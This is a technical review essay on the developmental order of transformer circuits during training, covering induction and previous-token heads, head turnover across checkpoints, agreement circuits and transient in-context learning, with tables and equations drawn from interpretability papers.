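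The circuit may no longer explain much of the lasting gain in perplexity. On a fixed set of heads, the selected prefix gave better matching through the first 1.2 billion tokens, but that advantage was gone at 100 billion. Other heads could have taken over the function, so this doesn't show that the circuit lost its advantage. However, the mechanism behind the lasting gain has not been demonstrated.

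In a further experiment, the same paper reports that a selected prefix also helps a 350-million-parameter model learn facts later. The nine pairs of losses are given to six decimal places, yet all differ by round amounts such as 0.020000, 0.030000 and 0.080000. Separately trained networks would almost never produce that pattern, so these results shouldn't count as evidence unless it is explained.

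### Enabling a later part, or leaving less to learn

Most of the clamping runs and the smeared keys don't distinguish the staged account from its rivals. They leave training with fewer parts to find, and any account in which the parts need each other predicts that this will speed up learning. The suppression of syntactic attention is better evidence that an early development can be necessary for a later one, although the later development is a behaviour rather than a second component. The data-order experiment also supports this, but only weakly, because its effects are small and it has few runs.

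Two comparisons hold the amount of learning fixed and vary only what is supplied. Patching attention patterns shows that a route from later positions enables earlier layers to store facts. Using first layers from different finished networks shows that a second layer learns faster when it can already read the first layer's output. Both comparisons involve a downstream part influencing an upstream one, which is the less obvious half of the staged account.

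None of these studies ran the most direct test of the other half, which would be to freeze a first layer as it was just before any induction head formed and train a fresh second layer on it. Two more runs would use the same first layer with its random starting weights and with its final weights. If the early version worked no better than the random one, the first layer's early training would have contributed nothing to the induction head. If it worked better than the random version but clearly worse than the final one, the upstream part would have helped first and been reshaped later, as the staged account says.

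## What order do the checkpoints of language models show?

Experiments that supply or withhold a part of the circuit need a new training run for every condition. Few researchers can afford this with large language models, so the evidence about order in these models comes mostly from saved checkpoints. The checkpoints show clearly that induction heads appear early in training, but it is much less clear whether previous-token heads appear before them.

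### One narrow window

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers during training. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its average loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). By the end, the difference was about 0.4 nats, so on average the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. More than three quarters of this gain appeared between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for large models is 1 to 2% of training. The difference then stayed roughly constant and was similar across model sizes, except in one-layer models, which never developed it.

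Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues identified them by their attention pattern, using a prefix-matching score. The loss curve also had a visible bump during this window, and most of the changes in prediction involved repeated text. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

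Several checks support a link between the heads and the gain. The window didn't coincide with a planned change in the learning rate, and using smeared keys shifted the heads and the gain together. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain, from the start of the window to the end of training.

This evidence does not establish the order in which the circuit's parts formed. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so two events could fall in the same interval without being simultaneous. The prefix-matching score shows only when the downstream head formed, so the published curves would look the same whether a previous-token head formed a billion tokens before the induction head or alongside it. Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that both developments have a common cause, such as the model learning at that point to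 combine layers through the residual stream.

The number of training tokens before induction heads form also varies between language models. In *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (2025), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider report that a simple equation combining batch size and context length predicts when these heads form. They also found that formation depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the data and how reliably the second token follows the first. The equation predicts when this final part of the circuit forms, but it doesn't show what the model built before it.

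### Five stages in a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives a more detailed sequence for a model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about three million parameters. It divides training at the turning points of the local learning coefficient, an estimate of how broad the region of low loss around the current weights is. This method requires no prior guess about what the model is learning. The researchers then looked for what had changed between consecutive turning points and found the following stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* later restated.

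1. The model learns which token tends to follow which (bigrams). This takes the first 900 steps.
2. It learns longer common sequences (n-grams), including some with gaps in them.
3. Previous-token heads begin to form.
4. Induction heads begin to form.
5. Training continues, but the study did not determine what mainly changes.

The evidence for the first stage is a score that compares the model's predictions with the real bigram frequencies. The score was lowest around the end of that stage, at only 0.3 nats above the minimum possible.

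This appears to be the order that the staged account predicts. The second stage also provides some of the best checkpoint evidence for the account's first claim, that the upstream part is useful by itself. In a model without MLPs, a prediction that depends on the last two tokens has to get the earlier one through an attention head. So if the model learned common three-token sequences in the second stage, some head was probably already carrying information from the previous token before any induction head was visible. The study notes that previous-token heads may be involved, and that attention to the previous token rose in some first-layer heads before the third stage.

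Another finding fits less well with the staged account, in which the upstream part forms first. During the second stage, the heads that would later become previous-token and induction heads began to compose, meaning that one began to write to the part of the residual stream that the other read from. According to the study, this happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Judged by weights, the connection between the two heads started to form before either head looked finished. The two parts therefore seem to overlap in when they form, as they do in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*.

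### Do the stages need a special explanation?

A sceptic could reply that we'd expect these stages whenever some abilities need components that others don't. The model can learn bigrams at once because they need no information about position. Longer sequences and attention to the previous token do need it, and an induction head also needs a record of the previous token. Each ability then improves slowly until its components exist and quickly afterwards, which gives an S-shaped curve like the one in the two-factor model. On this view, the boundaries between stages are only roughly discrete, because the model learns many other things in the same period.

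The reply explains well why there are stages, but it explains their order less fully than it seems to. Language models would learn bigrams first even if nothing depended on them, because bigrams help at almost every position and are easy to learn. As the two-factor model showed, the dependency between a previous-token head and an induction head doesn't determine which of them forms first.

A fair test would be to train the same model with positional information built in from the start. If the reply is right, longer sequences and previous-token attention should both appear sooner, while bigrams should appear at the same point as before.

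### Three models with about a billion active parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* follows heads in much larger public models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion for each token. The paper, a preprint by Yongzhong Xu, covers one training run of each model. It describes ten checkpoints per model but lists only nine each for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and eight for OLMoE.

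Xu tests each checkpoint on 2,000 random sequences of 256 tokens, in which a pair of tokens, A B, occurs once and A later occurs again. A head's selectivity is the attention it gives to the relevant position, divided by a baseline for the other positions. The companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives a formula in which that baseline is uniform attention. This would limit selectivity to about 255, but the same paper reports values above 80,000, so the baseline must be the average attention on the other positions. In that case, a head puts about 16% of its attention on the relevant position at a selectivity of 50, the threshold for induction heads, and about 28% at 100, the threshold for previous-token heads.

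The table gives the first checkpoint at which each model had several heads of each kind, with the checkpoint before it in brackets.

| Model | 3 induction heads with selectivity of at least 50 | 30 previous-token heads with selectivity of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens (1 billion) | 6 billion tokens (1 billion) |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion (10 billion) | 117 billion (52 billion) |
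| OLMoE | 20 billion (none earlier) | 20 billion (none earlier) |

In Pythia, both kinds crossed within an interval in which the amount of training grew sixfold. In OLMoE, both had crossed by the first published checkpoint. The order cannot be determined from either model.

The table doesn't show that OLMo's first induction heads formed without a previous-token head, even though it dates induction heads much earlier, which seems to be the opposite of the staged account. The date for previous-token heads marks when OLMo had thirty of them, or 12% of all its heads, while an induction head can work with the output of one good previous-token head. Xu also dates each model's most selective head of each kind, and reports that in every model both crossed their thresholds within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training. For OLMo, 2.1% is 64 billion tokens, so its best previous-token head must have passed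 by the checkpoint at 52 billion, even though its threshold was 100 instead of 30.

The upper end of that range is also misleading. It comes from Pythia, where 2.1% of training is the position of the checkpoint at 6 billion tokens. To calibrate the threshold, Xu also measures selectivity at five Pythia checkpoints, four of which are not in the main series. At the earliest, after about 2 billion tokens, the best head already had an induction selectivity of 125. The first induction head had therefore formed by 0.7% of training, a third of the figure from the main series.

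Some of the paper's dates also conflict. One passage says that induction appeared in OLMo at about 10 billion tokens, but a table of how many of the final induction heads had passed the threshold implies that one had passed at 2 billion. The same table puts one of Pythia's final induction heads over the threshold at 0.5 billion. The conclusion that induction heads form very early still holds, but these dates are too uncertain to order events that are close together.

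### A signal before the attention pattern

Xu also tracks how varied each head's output is across the test sequences. The measure, called the participation ratio, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the output varies:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the table of outputs, with one row per sequence. A head that writes nearly the same vector whatever the text has a ratio close to 1.

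In Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio jumped from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head gave the right position less attention than an average position. Its induction selectivity was still below 4 at 1.1 billion tokens but reached 172 by 6.3 billion. In every final induction head that Xu sampled, the ratio rose at or before the crossing, usually one or two checkpoints before. In previous-token heads, the ratio and selectivity rose at the same checkpoint.

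We'd see this if an induction head learned to copy from the context in general before it learned where to look, as in the freezing runs of Bietti and colleagues. But the ratio shows only that the output varies with the text, so the head might have been doing something unrelated to copying.

The companion paper applies the same measure to a 124-million-parameter model with 89 checkpoints about 200 steps apart. It dates each of the heads with the strongest signal to when its ratio first passed 15.

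| Kind of head | Number | Average step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5 | 840 | 800 to 1,000 |
| Previous-token | 9 | 1,556 | 800 to 4,600 |

The earliest induction head and the earliest previous-token head passed at the same checkpoint, step 800. Induction heads passed 700 steps earlier on average because more of the previous-token heads kept appearing later in training. The first few heads, not the averages, are relevant to which kind enabled the other, because a previous-token head that formed at step 4,600 can't have been necessary for an induction head that formed at step 1,000.

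### Attention sinks come later, and from the middle

Many heads in fully trained language models put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. These heads, called attention sinks, use the first token as a default when no other token is useful. In OLMo, their share of all heads rose from 7% at 117 billion training tokens to 70% at 264 billion, long after the first induction heads appeared. In OLMoE and Pythia, the share grew gradually, passing half by 419 billion and 300 billion tokens respectively.

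The sinks did not spread upwards from the bottom of the network. In all three models, the first two layers never contained one at any checkpoint. The earliest sinks appeared in the middle layers, or middle and later ones, and the layers just above the bottom acquired them last or not at all. OLMoE's third layer had none until about 2.5 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times later than its middle layers. (The exact start in OLMo is unclear, since the text reports a sink at 10 billion tokens and the table shows none at 52 billion.)

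Attention sinks aren't part of the induction circuit, so the order in which they form gives little direct evidence about that circuit. But it is evidence against any general rule that attention heads specialise from the lowest layer upwards.

### Heads that leave the circuit

An induction circuit can keep its function while the heads in it change. In Pythia, two of the three final induction heads were already present at 6 billion tokens, along with three others that later lost the induction pattern. The third final head became an induction head later and had a selectivity of 113 by the end. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. OLMo kept all its early heads and added new ones. Because of these changes, the early and final circuits share only about a third of their combined members.

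Xu used ablation to test whether heads that lost the pattern had also stopped contributing. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the repeated random tokens.

| Heads removed | At formation | At the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia's three early heads that lost the pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE's early heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |

Pythia's three heads had become attention sinks, and the model no longer used them for this task. In OLMoE, the two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. Removing one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large loss because the finished model's accuracy was below 5%. Removing another OLMoE head, which had always been a duplicate-token head and never an induction head, lowered accuracy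 by 3.2 points. Removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by about 0.5 points.

The idealised induction circuit has no duplicate-token head. Such a head may copy the position of the first A to the second A, so that a later head can attend to the token after the first A. Whatever its role, counting only heads with the induction pattern misses part of what the model uses. This evidence comes from a single model. Because its accuracy is so low, removing one random set of heads can shift the result by several points, so Xu compares each effect with those of removing four to eight random sets.

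Turnover can distort the apparent order of the parts. Researchers often choose the heads that matter in the finished model and trace them back through the checkpoints. If an early induction head has been replaced, they will date its replacement and conclude that induction heads formed late. In Pythia and OLMo, few previous-token heads lost their pattern, so tracing them back gives roughly the right date. Previous-token heads would then seem to have formed longer before induction heads than they did. Screening every head at each checkpoint, as Xu does, avoids this error.

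### Copying, withholding and retrieving by class

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a more complex circuit that resembles the induction circuit. Each prompt contains a few labelled sentences followed by an unlabelled one. The labels are arbitrary. For example, sentences about food might be labelled "foo" and film reviews "bar". In the fully trained models they studied, heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the residual stream at the position of its label. Later heads match the last sentence's class with these records and copy the corresponding label. The circuit has the same structure as an induction circuit, except that it looks for a label that follows, say, a sentence about food instead of a token that follows the token A.

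Three behaviours were tested at checkpoints of OLMo-2, a later family of open models. In half of the prompts, two labels each appeared twice. In the other half, four labels each appeared once, and a model could respond without giving a label.

| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that has appeared twice | by 21 billion tokens | by 42 billion |
| Usually withholds a label when none has repeated | between 315 and 839 billion | by 42 billion |
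| Prefers the label of the matching class when none has repeated | not by 4 trillion | by 630 billion |

The smaller model became much more likely to withhold a label on prompts without repeats. It gave one on 60 to 73% of them at the first three checkpoints and on 3 to 17% at the last three.

Gao and Gao describe the order as copying, then withholding, then retrieval by class. Neither model shows the full sequence, because the 1B model never learned to retrieve by class and the 7B model could already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint. The order therefore comes from combining two training runs with different endpoints. The evidence for the last step is also weaker than for the others. At 630 billion tokens, the 7B model chose correctly on about 20 of the 30 prompts, and a model guessing between two labels would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

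They say the dependencies require this order, because a model can't suppress copying before it can copy, and can't match by class before it has recorded the classes. Both reasons are plausible, but neither explains why withholding should come before retrieval.

Gao and Gao also trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. In six runs where retrieval always helped, the models learned to retrieve by class and never developed the signal that makes pretrained models withhold. Gao and Gao then made the right answer unpredictable whenever no label had repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed such a signal. So retrieval doesn't seem to depend on withholding, and the order in OLMo-2 probably has more to do with what helps a model predict ordinary text. From the checkpoints alone, we could easily have concluded that withholding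 was a prerequisite.

The checkpoints also show that a part's effect can change during training. Gao and Gao removed sixteen duplicate-token heads, which detect that a label has appeared before. On prompts without repeats, this made the early 7B model give labels more often and the fully trained model give them less often. Later training may have changed how the model uses these early heads, or the heads themselves may have changed.

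### Factual knowledge across checkpoints

Studies of factual recall also find turnover among components. In *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), Hakimi and colleagues followed the attention heads and feed-forward layers of OLMo-7B through pretraining, and classified each as general or as specific to an entity, a type of relation or a single fact. The model first relied on general components, which later specialised. Attention heads changed roles more often than feed-forward layers did.

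In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou and colleagues (2025) studied pretrained models as they were trained further on new facts. The circuits for these facts formed and were then refined, with changes moving from deeper to shallower layers. The middle and deeper layers first developed the ability to extract the answer, and the lower layers later stored richer information about the subject.

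That order resembles what Zucchet and colleagues found, where a late attention route let earlier layers store facts. But a pretrained model already has attention heads that can retrieve facts, so it may not learn in the same order as a model starting from random weights.

### How checkpoints create or hide an order

A hypothetical training run shows how easily the apparent order can change. Suppose a previous-token head begins to form at step 1,000, and its attention to the correct position then grows by one percentage point every 20 steps. An induction head starts at step 1,150 and grows at the same rate, so it stays 150 steps behind.

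| How the researcher dates the heads | Previous-token head | Induction head | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 16% attention, every step saved | 1,320 | 1,470 | previous-token head first, by 150 steps |
| Previous-token head at 28%, induction head at 16%, every step saved | 1,560 | 1,470 | induction head first, by 90 steps |
| Both at 16%, checkpoints every 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 2,000 | same time |
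| Both at 16%, checkpoints every 1,400 steps | 1,400 | 2,800 | previous-token head first, by 1,400 steps |

The second row uses roughly the attention levels that correspond to Xu's two thresholds. The previous-token head gets the later date because its threshold is higher. The last two rows use the same threshold for both heads and differ only in when the researcher saved the model. With one checkpoint spacing, the gap between the two heads' dates disappears, and with the other, it looks more than nine times as long as it is.

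Saving more checkpoints narrows the interval in which each head must have formed, but it can't make two thresholds comparable. A more careful study would report the whole curve for each head, or check whether the order stays the same over a range of thresholds. It would also compare the first head of each kind, rather than three heads of one kind with thirty of the other.

Even perfect dating would not remove random variation between training runs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* includes six models with 51 million parameters that differ only in their random seeds. All six learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. The heads that the paper's method picked out were all in the first of eight layers in one model, and all in the last three layers in the other five. If a circuit's location can vary this much, the order in which its parts form may vary too, and each of the larger models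 in this section comes from a single run.

If the previous-token head led by 150 steps on average, and the lead were normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 300 steps, the induction head would form first in about 31% of runs. If each head were equally likely to form first, three independent runs would still all show the same order a quarter of the time.

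## Do the early parts survive in the finished circuit?

Xu found in training checkpoints that an induction circuit can keep working while some heads drop out of it and others become part of it. This complicates the staged account. If an early part helps a circuit form and then drops out, researchers who study only the finished model won't find it. Even when the part remains, they still need to know whether its role has changed.

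The most detailed evidence comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), in which Yao, Boguraev and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement through one training run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds.

### The agreement task and its two scores

After "The key to the cabinet", a model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should prefer "are". The noun just before the verb is "cabinet" in both sentences, so the model has to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) across several tokens. A pair of sentences counts as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both.

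Up to step 512, the models nearly always ranked the singular verb above the plural, and none reached 2% accuracy. By step 2,000 of 143,000, median accuracy over the ten seeds was 96.9%, with a range of 88.5% to 100%. The median was 91.7% at the end of training. Pythia 1B's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period. The models therefore learned agreement in the first 1.4% of training, and their behaviour changed little afterwards.

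To find the responsible components, Yao and colleagues measure the agreement gap, the average log ratio between the probabilities of two verbs. Take a sentence $b$ and its twin $s$, which differs only in the subject's number. $G^b$ compares $b$'s verb with $s$'s verb after sentence $b$. $G^s$ makes the same comparison after sentence $s$, so it is negative in a model that gets agreement right. The two scores for a set of components $C$ are

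$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}.$$

To test necessity, they replace the activations of $C$ with averages over many sentences, which removes the information about grammatical number. To test sufficiency, they replace them with the activations from the twin sentence. A score of 100% then means changing $C$ shifts the verb preference as much as changing the subject.

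In the finished Pythia 1B, for example, $G^b$ is 3.48 and $G^s$ is −3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing the output of one head in layer 13 with its average lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Swapping in the head's output from the twin sentence changes the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is 68%.

### Fewer neurons, mostly the same ones

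Pythia 1B has 131,072 MLP neurons. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked them by multiplying each neuron's activation at the subject's position by the gradient of the agreement gap with respect to that activation. They then estimated how many of the top neurons are needed for both scores to reach 50%. The table shows this number alongside the lower of the two scores for each of the three main attention heads. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

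| Step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The smaller sets consist mostly of neurons from the larger ones. Of the 83 neurons at step 5,000, 70 had been among the 555 at step 2,000, whereas a random choice would have included fewer than one on average. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 had been in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set of 31.

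So the finished circuit consists largely of neurons that were already involved early, but at least 94% of the early set is missing from it. The missing neurons may still contribute. Suppose 500 neurons have equal effects that add up, so that 250 of them produce half the total. If ten neurons then become 50 times as strong, those ten alone produce half, even though the other 490 haven't changed. The measurements show that the effect became concentrated in fewer neurons, but we can't tell from the size of the set whether the rest lost their function.

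### A new route for the same signal

The head that carried most of the information about grammatical number to the verb's position also changed. Until step 8,000 it was head 7 in layer 15, and by step 18,000 it was head 7 in layer 13.

To find out which head a neuron feeds, Yao and colleagues swap the neuron's activation for its value in the twin sentence and measure the effect on the verb. They then repeat the swap while holding fixed what head $h$ carries from the neuron's position. The difference is the part of the neuron's effect that travels through $h$:

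$$\mathrm{RSuff}_{n \to h} = \mathrm{Suff}(n) - \mathrm{Suff}(n;\ h\ \text{blocked}).$$

If a swap has a 4% effect normally and a 1% effect with the head blocked, three quarters of the effect went through that head. For a neuron that comes after a head, the researchers swap the head's output and then restore the neuron's original activation.

Yao and colleagues did this for the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each of three positions. Early in training, these neurons mainly fed the layer-15 head or read from it. As the layer-13 head grew stronger, many neurons in earlier layers fed both heads, and by the end most of the neurons worked with the layer-13 head. The researchers ranked the neurons again at each checkpoint, so some of the shift could come from new neurons entering the top 32. But because the sets overlap so much, many of the same neurons probably changed which head they worked with.

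The new head also drew on the preposition after the subject, a position the old head had hardly used. At step 5,000, about 20 times as much of the new head's effect came from the subject as from the preposition, but by the end of training it was only about twice as much. Part of the upstream computation therefore seems to have developed at the preposition after the new route had begun to form.

Yao and colleagues built a circuit by hand from the final checkpoint, using only the layer-13 head and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural subjects and hardly at all to singular ones. The other eight, in layers 14 and 15, turn the head's output into a preference between verbs, although five of them shift that preference toward the wrong verb. The circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Including all the MLP neurons in those layers and positions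 raises necessity to 83% and sufficiency to 88%.

Those eight neurons suggest a reason for the takeover. Layers 14 and 15 can both refine the output of a head in layer 13, but no later layer can refine the output of a head in layer 15, which is the last layer. Yao and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the other runs give little support for it as a general one.

### How far the ten seeds agree

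Across the ten runs of Pythia-410M, the results for neurons were more consistent than those for heads. In every run, half the effect came from fewer neurons at the end of training than at step 2,000. The table groups the runs by what happened to the leading head between those two checkpoints. Two runs in which training loss rose suddenly share a separate row.

| Leading head | Runs | Subject neurons at step 2,000 | At the end |
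|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 4 | 462 to 766 | 6 to 29 |
| Moved to an earlier layer | 3 | 345 to 472 | 14 to 58 |
| Moved to a later layer | 1 | 569 | 8 |
| Changed, in runs with loss spikes | 2 | 446 and 491 | 255 and 30 |

Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head changed in six of the ten runs. In all ten, at least one of the three strongest heads at step 2,000 was no longer in the top three by the end.

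The neurons with the largest effects were more persistent. For each run, Yao and colleagues took the smallest set and calculated what share of its neurons appeared in the sets at all checkpoints after step 8,000. The median was 85%.

In ordinary runs, most of the early neurons drop out of the set, and the small late sets usually consist of neurons that were in the earlier, larger ones. After a loss spike, however, a model can end up using almost entirely different neurons for the same ability. In one of the two runs with spikes, the final 30 neurons included none of the 12 from step 50,000, although the spike had not damaged the model's ability to make verbs agree. In the other, the model lost much of that ability and learned it again, and its final 255 neurons included only one of the earlier 35.

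### What the takeover says about the staged account

In Pythia 1B, a core of the early neurons outlasted the first route, and a later head, in layer 13, began using them. Many of the subject neurons that this head later used already carried information about number when the head was still weak. In this second route, then, a new downstream part clearly formed around an existing upstream part, as the staged account's second claim describes.

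This doesn't show how the first route formed. Agreement appeared between steps 512 and 2,000, but the first list of neurons is from step 2,000, when both the neurons and the first heads were already in place. We also don't know whether the layer-13 head needed those particular neurons, because nobody has trained the model without them.

The evidence is even weaker for the third claim, that gradient through the new head reshaped the neurons. The neurons could have started to feed the layer-13 head without changing, if that head learned to read a direction they were already writing.

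The timing also rules out the new head as the main cause of the shrinking neuron set. By step 5,000, the set had fallen from 555 neurons to 83, while the layer-15 head still scored more than four times as high as the new layer-13 head. In four of the smaller models, the set shrank just as sharply even though the leading head never changed.

Yao and colleagues did not measure whether gradient through the new head caused any of these changes. One could test this by retraining the model from about step 5,000 and blocking the pre-cached gradient that passes back through the layer-13 head. The head could still learn to read the neurons but could no longer reshape them. If the neurons developed in the same way, this gradient would not be the cause.

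They hypothesize that the scattered early circuit serves as a scaffold for the later, sparser one, but they have not tested this. Disabling the layer-15 head early in training would show whether the layer-13 route can form without it.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Replacing a head doesn't have to change what the circuit computes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, reached this conclusion from a different task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". In the Pythia models, the circuit for this task works in three steps:

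1. Induction heads or duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer later attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. On a different task, completing a date range with a later year, the main head that found the next item in a sequence lost this function late in training, just as another head gained it. The model's performance stayed roughly stable through such changes.

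For the task with names, Tigges and colleagues tested whether the three steps survived. At each checkpoint, they looked for the heads then performing each role. They measured the effect of removing those heads' contribution to the next step, as a share of the effect of removing everything that could influence that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They did not shift dramatically in any model when individual heads changed roles.

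This is good evidence that a circuit's organisation can outlast its individual components. But the researchers started measuring only once every type of head was present, so the results don't show how the organisation arose. They also tested whether the algorithm stayed stable on only this one task. For agreement, one of the four tasks they studied, they tracked only performance and which components belonged to the circuit.

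How stable an algorithm looks also depends on how much detail we use to describe it. Both at step 2,000 and at the end of training, the agreement circuit in Pythia 1B detects grammatical number, moves it to the verb's position and selects a verb. A description that included the layers would show a change, because the finished circuit processes the signal in two further layers after the main head moves it.

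### Induction heads that take on another function

Some heads stay in place but change what they do. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, a function-vector head helps the model name the capital of a new country. An induction head can't copy that capital because it isn't in the prompt.

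To identify these heads, they shuffle the answers in a prompt so that it no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads started out as induction heads, with induction scores comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

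At the end of training, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters, while keeping the strongest function-vector heads, hurt performance on such tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it considerably.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function, or the heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention serves more purposes. They favour the first, but acknowledge that it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The one-way pattern is also less informative than it seems, because induction heads form about 15,000 steps earlier, which leaves far fewer chances to see a function-vector head turn into an induction head.

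They suggested that future work remove induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to this by removing most of the training signal that favors these heads. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way, and another whose loss left out every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context (31.7% of all tokens).

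At step 5,000, the ordinary model predicted repeated random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, while the model without this incentive reached 13.3%. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were excluded. Over all of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads attended strongly to the token after an earlier match, compared with one in the other model.

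Yet the second model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that generally require more than copying, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it outperformed the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Both models began to improve on this stricter test at about the same time. Function-vector heads still formed in the second model, and they still mattered.

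This later ability therefore does not require the usual burst of strong induction heads. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea could still be true, because some matching survived in the second model. The main comparison uses one seed, though two more seeds and a larger model showed similar trends.

Şahin and colleagues also investigated why some matching survived, in an experiment that bears on how a later head starts to read an earlier one. They took the output of layer 4 from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when that layer had previous-token heads but neither it nor the layers below had strong induction heads. They inserted this output into the same model with its untrained starting weights. The highest matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads were among the top five at the end of ordinary training.

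Some heads' random initial weights apparently let them read an upstream signal slightly better than other heads do. A previous-token head that forms for other reasons can give those heads a small advantage, even when training doesn't reward copying. But the inserted output contains everything in the residual stream at that layer, so the effect may not come from the previous-token heads alone.

### A strategy that forms and then fades

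The agreement circuit kept a core of its upstream neurons and changed the head that reads them, but the opposite can also happen. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the picture task from their clamping experiments. The model again has to label a picture after seeing two labelled ones, but each of the 12,800 classes now keeps its label throughout training. The model can therefore read the label from the context or memorise it.

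To tell these strategies apart, they swapped the two labels in the context. A model that relies on the context then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training.

The model first relied on the context and later on memory, though the later strategy worked only when the correct label also appeared somewhere in the context. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, with the balance gradually shifting towards memory.

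The second-layer heads survived with little change. They kept attending to a label and copying it, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining the first layer from each checkpoint with the second layer from the end of training. After the initial plateau, the combined models behaved much like the original checkpoints.

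The lasting strategy also helped the temporary one to form. When labels varied between sequences, so that only the context was useful, the model went a long time without improving. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer and output matrix from the finished model and froze them.

Those weights had already been through a phase of reading labels from the context, which could explain why they helped. So Singh and colleagues took weights from another model, trained only on data where the context strategy doesn't work. These helped too, but only if taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that model's training. With earlier or later weights, the model didn't learn.

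A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. The vectors $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second-layer parts, $a$ the first-layer part that the context strategy needs and $d$ the one that the memory strategy needs:

$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

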